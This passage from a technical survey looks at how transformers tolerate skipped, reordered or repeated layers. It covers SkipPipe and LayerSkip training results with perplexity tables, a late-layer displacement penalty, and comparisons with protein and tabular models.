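The most direct way to make a model more tolerant is to leave layers out during training. LayerDrop (2020) does this, and Blagoev and colleagues credit it with showing that models trained this way tolerate missing layers better. Shibata and colleagues list LayerDrop and LayerShuffle, which shuffles the order of the layers instead, among the training methods meant to reduce redundancy between layers.

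SkipPipe, a training method from Blagoev and colleagues, skips layers mainly to save time. It divides a model into stages of several consecutive layers and places them on different computers. Each small batch of text takes a route that skips a quarter or a third of the stages. Every route includes the first stage, because skipping it at random slowed learning in a small test model. Routes skip the other stages equally often, and a route may swap at most two neighbouring stages. In simulated networks of distant computers, SkipPipe cut the time per training step by up to 55%.

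The researchers trained three versions of a 500-million-parameter Llama model and then removed random stages, always keeping the first. The table gives perplexity on scientific papers:

| Stages missing in the test | Ordinary training | A quarter missing in training | A third missing in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.59 | 8.32 | 8.96 |
| 25% | 29.58 | 8.50 | 9.80 |
| 33% | 33.35 | 10.57 | 9.00 |
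| 50% | 81 | 9.90 | 9.57 |

With half the stages missing, the ordinary model's perplexity rose to more than nine times its normal value, while the perplexity of the model trained with a third missing rose by only 7%. The three models share an architecture, so the difference must come from training. Training with missing stages appears to do little harm when all the stages are present. One version's perplexity was then 4% higher than the ordinary model's and the other's was 3% lower, and single training runs can easily differ by that much.

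The models' tolerance was also specific to the kind of removal they were trained on. The model trained with a quarter of its stages missing did worse without a third of them than without half. The other model did worse without a quarter than without half. In both cases the share to remove wasn't a whole number of stages, so the researchers ran only the first half of the layers in one stage. The models had learned to work without whole stages, but not with half of one. Blagoev and colleagues infer that layers in the same stage learn to work together, and suggest also running partial stages during training.

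### Training for earlier predictions

LayerSkip (2024) adds a next-token loss at every layer during training, using the same unembedding for each layer. The model can then draft several tokens with its early layers and check them in a single pass through the remaining layers. The full model's choice replaces any token that fails the check.

With this procedure, a LayerSkip model with 1.5 billion parameters had 77.4% of its drafts accepted and ran 1.76 times as fast. Blagoev and colleagues' SkipPipe model, which was trained without a special loss for early predictions, had 62.8% accepted and ran 1.41 times as fast. The models differ in size, so we can't rank the methods by these figures, but the SkipPipe result shows that training with missing stages can make the middle of a model usable as an exit.

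Shibata and colleagues took a different approach, which leaves the predictions of intermediate layers out of the loss. They penalise large changes in the stream's direction, measured by the displacement $\Psi_i$, particularly near the end of the model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i \Psi_i, \qquad w = \text{softmax}(\alpha, 2\alpha, \dots, L\alpha)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on late layers. With $\alpha = 1$, the last layer receives about 63% of the weight and the one before it 23%. The penalty covers all layers because penalising only the last one moved the jump to the second-to-last layer.

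In a 30-layer model with 3.4 billion parameters, displacement at the last layer fell from 0.076 to 0.002, which corresponds to a fall in angle from about 32 to 5 degrees. Shibata and colleagues report a lower loss than in ordinary models at every intermediate exit, at all three model sizes they tried. The middle layers may have worked out more of the answer, or their states may simply be easier for the unembedding to decode because the last layers barely turn the stream. Fitting a tuned lens to both kinds of model would help to separate these explanations. The researchers didn't skip or swap individual middle layers, so the effect on those interventions is unknown.

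The penalty improved benchmark results slightly. In the smallest model, the average score rose from 47.5% to 48.5% in the main comparison. Over ten pairs of training runs, however, the mean gain was only 0.41 points, and the ordinary model scored higher in three of the ten. The larger models gained 0.4 and 0.6 points in single runs. Training with the penalty took about as long as usual but needed between 8.5% and 35.6% more memory, with the largest increase in the largest model.

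### Proteins and tables

Models trained on other kinds of data allow a broader comparison, although they differ in too many ways to isolate any one cause. Protein language models treat a protein as a sequence of about 20 kinds of amino acid and learn to predict hidden or upcoming ones. Siji and colleagues studied 26 of these models from seven families. Like Csordás and colleagues in their Llama experiments, they skipped a layer at some positions in the sequence and measured the effect at others.

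In most model families, skipping late layers had little effect, and the difference between late and earlier layers was greater in larger models. This pattern appeared both in models that predict the next amino acid and in models that fill in gaps, so it doesn't require next-token prediction. The gap-filling models also had a second region of weak effects among their early layers. The measure doesn't capture effects that a layer has only within a single position in the sequence.

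Two model families departed from the usual pattern. In ProGen3, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, the contrast didn't grow with model size. In ESM3, which was trained on protein structures and functions as well as sequences, the weakest effects were in the early layers. Its predictions of mutation effects hardly improved over the first 60% of the layers, where its representations of a protein's sequence and structure were very similar. Siji and colleagues therefore suspect that these layers mainly align the two. DPLM2 was also trained on sequences and structures but showed no such division between early and later layers, possibly because its training started from a model already trained on sequences.

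Balef and colleagues tested six models that classify the rows of a table from labelled examples. Skipping early layers usually did the most harm, but TabICL and LimiX-2M were less sensitive. Both process their input more thoroughly before the first layer, which supports the idea that an early layer is hard to remove when it has to complete the embedding. Swapping layers did more damage than in language models, especially in TabPFN v2.

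The researchers then trained a small model with an architecture similar to TabPFN v2's, once with six separate layers and once with a single layer that ran up to six times. The two versions performed almost identically, while a single layer run only once did clearly worse. Every layer in the looped version is the same, so swapping layers can't change anything. Dependence on layer order may therefore come from training the layers separately, rather than being something the task requires. The experiment was small, and both versions performed worse than the best tabular models.

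| Feature | Language models | Protein models | Tabular models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers matter most | The first layer almost always | In most families, but not ESM3 | In four of six models |
| Most later layers are safe to skip | Often, except the last | Weak effects on other positions in most families | Yes, usually including the last |
| Neighbouring layers can swap places | Often, in the middle | No data | Usually harmful |
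| Repeating a layer helps | Rarely | No data | Slightly, in two models |

### What a frozen model can tell us

In the SkipPipe experiment, the ordinary model's stages depend heavily on one another, while most stages are dispensable in the model trained with a third of them missing. Both models have the same architecture, so results from testing only one of them can't be generalized to the architecture.

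Skipping or reordering the layers of a frozen model therefore shows how those layers work together after a particular course of training. The residual stream makes it possible for a model to tolerate such changes, but training affects which changes it tolerates and how well. Redundant late layers appear in both language and protein models, which suggests that common training methods tend to produce them, although ESM3 shows that late layers needn't be the most redundant. To establish what transformers have in common, researchers would need to train the same architecture in several ways and apply the same skips, swaps and repeats to each version.
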